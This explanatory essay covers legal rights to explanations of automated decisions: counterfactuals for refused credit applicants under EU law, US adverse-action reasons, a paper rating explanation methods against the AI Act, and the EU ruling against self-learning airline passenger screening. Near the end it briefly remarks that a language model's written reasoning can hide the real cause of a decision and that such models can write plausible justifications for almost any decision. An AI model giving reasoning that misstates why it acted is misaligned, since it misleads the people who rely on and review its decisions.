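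Someone who had never seen the formula could find the first statement by trial and error. They enter an income of €40,000, leaving the debt unchanged, and the model approves. They then keep trying the midpoint between the highest income it has refused and the lowest it has approved. The model approves €32,000 and €28,000 but refuses €26,000. After 14 such trials, they know the threshold to within one euro. The same method works on a neural network with a billion parameters.

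The search assumes a single threshold, which a complicated model may not have, so a careful lender would also try some higher incomes. Searching over many inputs at once is much harder. But the Court asked how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, and didn't require the smallest such change, which Barceló and colleagues proved hard to find for neural networks. A lender can usually start with the two or three inputs the applicant is most likely to ask about.

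The most useful counterfactual depends on what the applicant wants to do. In Górski's example, a 55-year-old is told that the lender would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but the explanation may give them grounds for an age discrimination complaint. Someone who only wants the loan would rather hear that cancelling their credit cards would help.

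### A true explanation of a bad rule

Neither statement in the example shows that the lender has a good reason to count debt twice. The model could have learned to do so from a group of past borrowers who lost their jobs when a local factory closed, and who happened to have large debts.

A counterfactual can also leave out the fact the applicant most needs. Suppose the model requires €10,000 in the applicant's district but only €5,000 in the next one. Someone with the same income and debt who lived across the road would have got the loan. The statements about earning more and owing less are still true, but the applicant can't tell from them that the address mattered.

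The ruling offers some protection here, because the applicant must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case. An applicant who learns that the company used their address can ask whether a different address would have changed the result. It is harder to ask this if the model infers the district from something else, such as the branch where the applicant banks, so a regulator would also have to test for unequal treatment across many applications.

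Errors in the data are easier to deal with. If €6,000 of the €9,000 debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct total is €18,000, not €24,000, and the lender should have approved the loan. The applicant can learn from the counterfactual that debt mattered, but they also need to see the figure the lender used. The GDPR gives people a separate right to see their data, and another to have mistakes corrected.

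### Other European duties

A new consumer credit directive took effect on 20 November 2026. According to Górski, it lets people ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed whether they could afford the credit. If the assessment involved automated processing of personal data, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing and how it affected the decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee make a real decision. The directive's requirement would still apply in that case if the assessment involved automated processing.

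The directive also extends the EU's credit rules to "buy now, pay later" offers. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reports that countries still differ in how they have implemented the directive, so people's rights in practice may depend on where they live.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is also broader because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. It covers certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. For example, a job applicant rejected by a manager could ask what part an AI ranking played.

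Credit assessment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive already provides that right. This conclusion may be too broad, since "to the extent" could leave Article 86 in force wherever it gives the applicant something that the directive doesn't.

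The start date of Article 86's right to an explanation is also uncertain. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The Act can be read as already granting the right, or as leaving it unusable until December 2027 because it depends on a list of high-risk systems whose rules don't apply until then.

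### The American list of reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from answering only that the applicant's score was too low.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car, for example, must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It can therefore meet the American requirement without understanding the pattern, as long as it can identify which factors lowered the score.

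Under the commentary, a lender can choose the main reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the example above, the applicant gets 24,000 points for income and −18,000 for debt.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on debt | Main reason |
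|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 26,000 | 7,500 | 2,000 points | 3,000 points | Debt |
| All applicants | 34,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 points | 2,000 points | Income |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the main reason changes. Heat maps that depend on a baseline image have the same problem. The European counterfactuals avoid it because they don't compare the applicant with anyone else.

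In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, told lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate, specific reasons for refusing credit. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, and in November 2025 it proposed removing from Regulation B the principle that a lending practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Neither step changed the duty to give specific reasons. But without the principle, a refused applicant who learns that the age of their car counted against them could find it harder to argue that this factor unfairly excludes a particular group.

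### Rating explanation methods against the AI Act

Companies that must comply with Article 86 might want to know which explanation method to use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten common methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. They then judged how much each property matters under each part of the Act.

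For Article 86, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, gets 0.67 by their formula. The table gives the ratings used to calculate these scores.

| Property | Weight | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that influenced the output | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves out no factor that influenced it | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stays stable | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
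| Uses few factors | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The formula averages the first two rows, takes a weighted average of the next two, and then averages those results with the last row. DiCE loses most on stability because its search starts at random. An applicant might be told to earn €4,000 more after one run, and to owe €2,000 less after the next. Two people with identical applications could find this arbitrary, but both answers are true and either could help someone contest a refusal. The Court of Justice suggested this type of explanation for CK.

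SHAP's top ratings for accuracy are also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which using SHAP to predict whether raising an input would raise or lower the output worked little better than guessing. Refused applicants often want to know this. If SHAP's first two ratings were 3 instead of 5, its total would fall to 0.67, the same as DiCE's.

Sovrano and colleagues don't present the scores as proof of compliance, and the scores are more useful as a list of what to check than as a reason to choose SHAP. ChatGPT generated the first set of ratings, and the team revised every one after checking the research. The ranking stayed the same when they tried different legal weights, but this doesn't test the ratings themselves.

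### Justification instead of technical explanation

Górski thinks companies are giving consumers the wrong kind of explanation. Developers created methods like SHAP to find faults in their models, and ordinary people have trouble using the results. Górski cites studies in which lawyers didn't know what to make of such explanations, and tax lawyers found them completely unlike the arguments they were used to. A company that sends this material to a consumer may formally comply with the law while telling the person nothing they can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

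Górski's alternative relies on a philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to state the facts, identify the relevant law and show how the decision follows, but doesn't have to describe the mental process behind it. If the judge relied on an expert, it isn't enough to say that the expert decided. Górski would similarly require a bank that uses a credit score to set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

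A bank that told the applicant to owe €2,000 less would also have to say why it counts debt twice, which the counterfactual did not explain. It could do that without understanding every detail of its model, for example by showing that 12% of past borrowers just below its threshold failed to repay, compared with 4% of those just above it. An applicant could challenge those figures or argue that the bank had used the wrong comparison group.

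A persuasive argument can hide the real cause of a decision, just as a language model's written reasoning can. Judges' stated reasons can also differ from their motives, but a higher court can overturn a judgment if those reasons don't support it. A bank's justification gives a credit applicant the same protection only if the applicant can take the case to someone with the power to examine the model and reverse the decision.

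Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to help keep them accurate. This would make the problem worse if nobody checked them, because language models are good at writing plausible justifications for almost any decision.

Górski doesn't discuss the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which answers part of the complaint. The Court also rejects bare formulas and wants information that people can use. But the explanation must describe the procedure the company actually applied, so a justification would have to be accurate about the decision as well as convincing.

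Technical explanation and justification also differ less sharply than Górski suggests. Technical methods produce counterfactuals, from which people can learn what to change or what to complain about. Górski's criticism applies better to the overall weights that some courts have accepted. An appeal court in Amsterdam, for instance, required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all its decisions. Someone refused because of their credit history might then learn only that income accounts for half of the total.

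### Flagging airline passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details to a national unit that looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The details include the route, contact information, form of payment and baggage. The unit's computers compare them with police databases and "pre-determined criteria", and staff then review each match. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in June 2022.

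The Court noted that the automated matches were often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches rejected them for at least five out of every six people identified. That figure includes matches from both the databases and the criteria, so it doesn't show which was less reliable.

The Court held that the criteria couldn't come from a self-learning system that changes them or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that criteria a system can rewrite while in use aren't "pre-determined", as the directive requires. It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, staff can't properly review the match, and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court, particularly for discrimination.

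Discrimination is a realistic worry with this data. The directive forbids criteria based on race, religion, health and several other characteristics, and the Court held that even neutral criteria must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Booking records can reveal what someone eats and where they usually travel. A self-learning system could use a combination of such details as a stand-in for religion without anyone intending it, just as diagnostic models may use traces of race in X-rays.

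*CJEU Case C-817/19*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), reproduces the formal ruling, which doesn't mention self-learning systems. But the ruling upholds the directive on the condition that authorities follow the Court's interpretation, which includes the bar on using them.

The scope of the ban is less clear. If developers trained a model on past cases and then froze it, the model wouldn't be changing its criteria, so the first reason might not apply. The second would still apply if nobody could understand how the model worked. If a computer found a short list of rules, and staff read and approved them before use, neither reason seems to apply.

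Flagged passengers don't have the same right to an explanation as CK. A counterfactual suits a credit applicant, but one such as "we would not have stopped you if you had paid by card" would teach smugglers how to avoid attention. The Court therefore allows the authorities to keep the criteria secret at first, provided that the passenger understands enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

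### Would an opaque system catch more criminals?

Barring opaque screening systems may let more crime go undetected. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are smugglers, and fixed criteria flag 300 people, 50 of them smugglers. If an opaque system also flagged 300 people but caught 80 of the smugglers, the bar would let 30 more through. It would also lead to checks on 250 innocent people instead of 220, which should matter to anyone who cares about passengers' rights.

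It is hard to know whether such a difference exists. The five-in-six figure is the share of flagged people who were innocent, but to compare the systems we also need to know how many criminals each one missed. Authorities usually know who was a criminal only among the passengers they investigated. A model trained on those cases might become very good at predicting whom officers choose to investigate, and it would look accurate when tested on the same cases.

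Even an excellent model would need human review. Among a million passengers, 100 of them smugglers, a model that flagged 99% of the smugglers and 1% of everyone else would flag 99 smugglers and 9,999 innocent people. Under the ruling, staff mustn't pass a match on to the police unless their review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. That review is easier if the officer knows why a passenger was flagged, for example because they bought a one-way ticket in cash an hour before departure. An officer who sees only a score has no lead to follow, so an opaque system could lose some of its advantage at this stage.

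Authorities could also use machine learning to search past cases for a short set of rules, then set those rules before screening begins. Models that people can read often predict almost as well as black boxes on data in tables, but only a test on passenger records would show whether they do for passenger screening.

The most likely loss is speed. Smugglers change their routes and habits when they learn what attracts attention, and a self-learning system could adjust as soon as new cases came in. The Court requires authorities to review their criteria regularly and update them based on experience, but people have to approve each change, and smugglers can exploit the delay.
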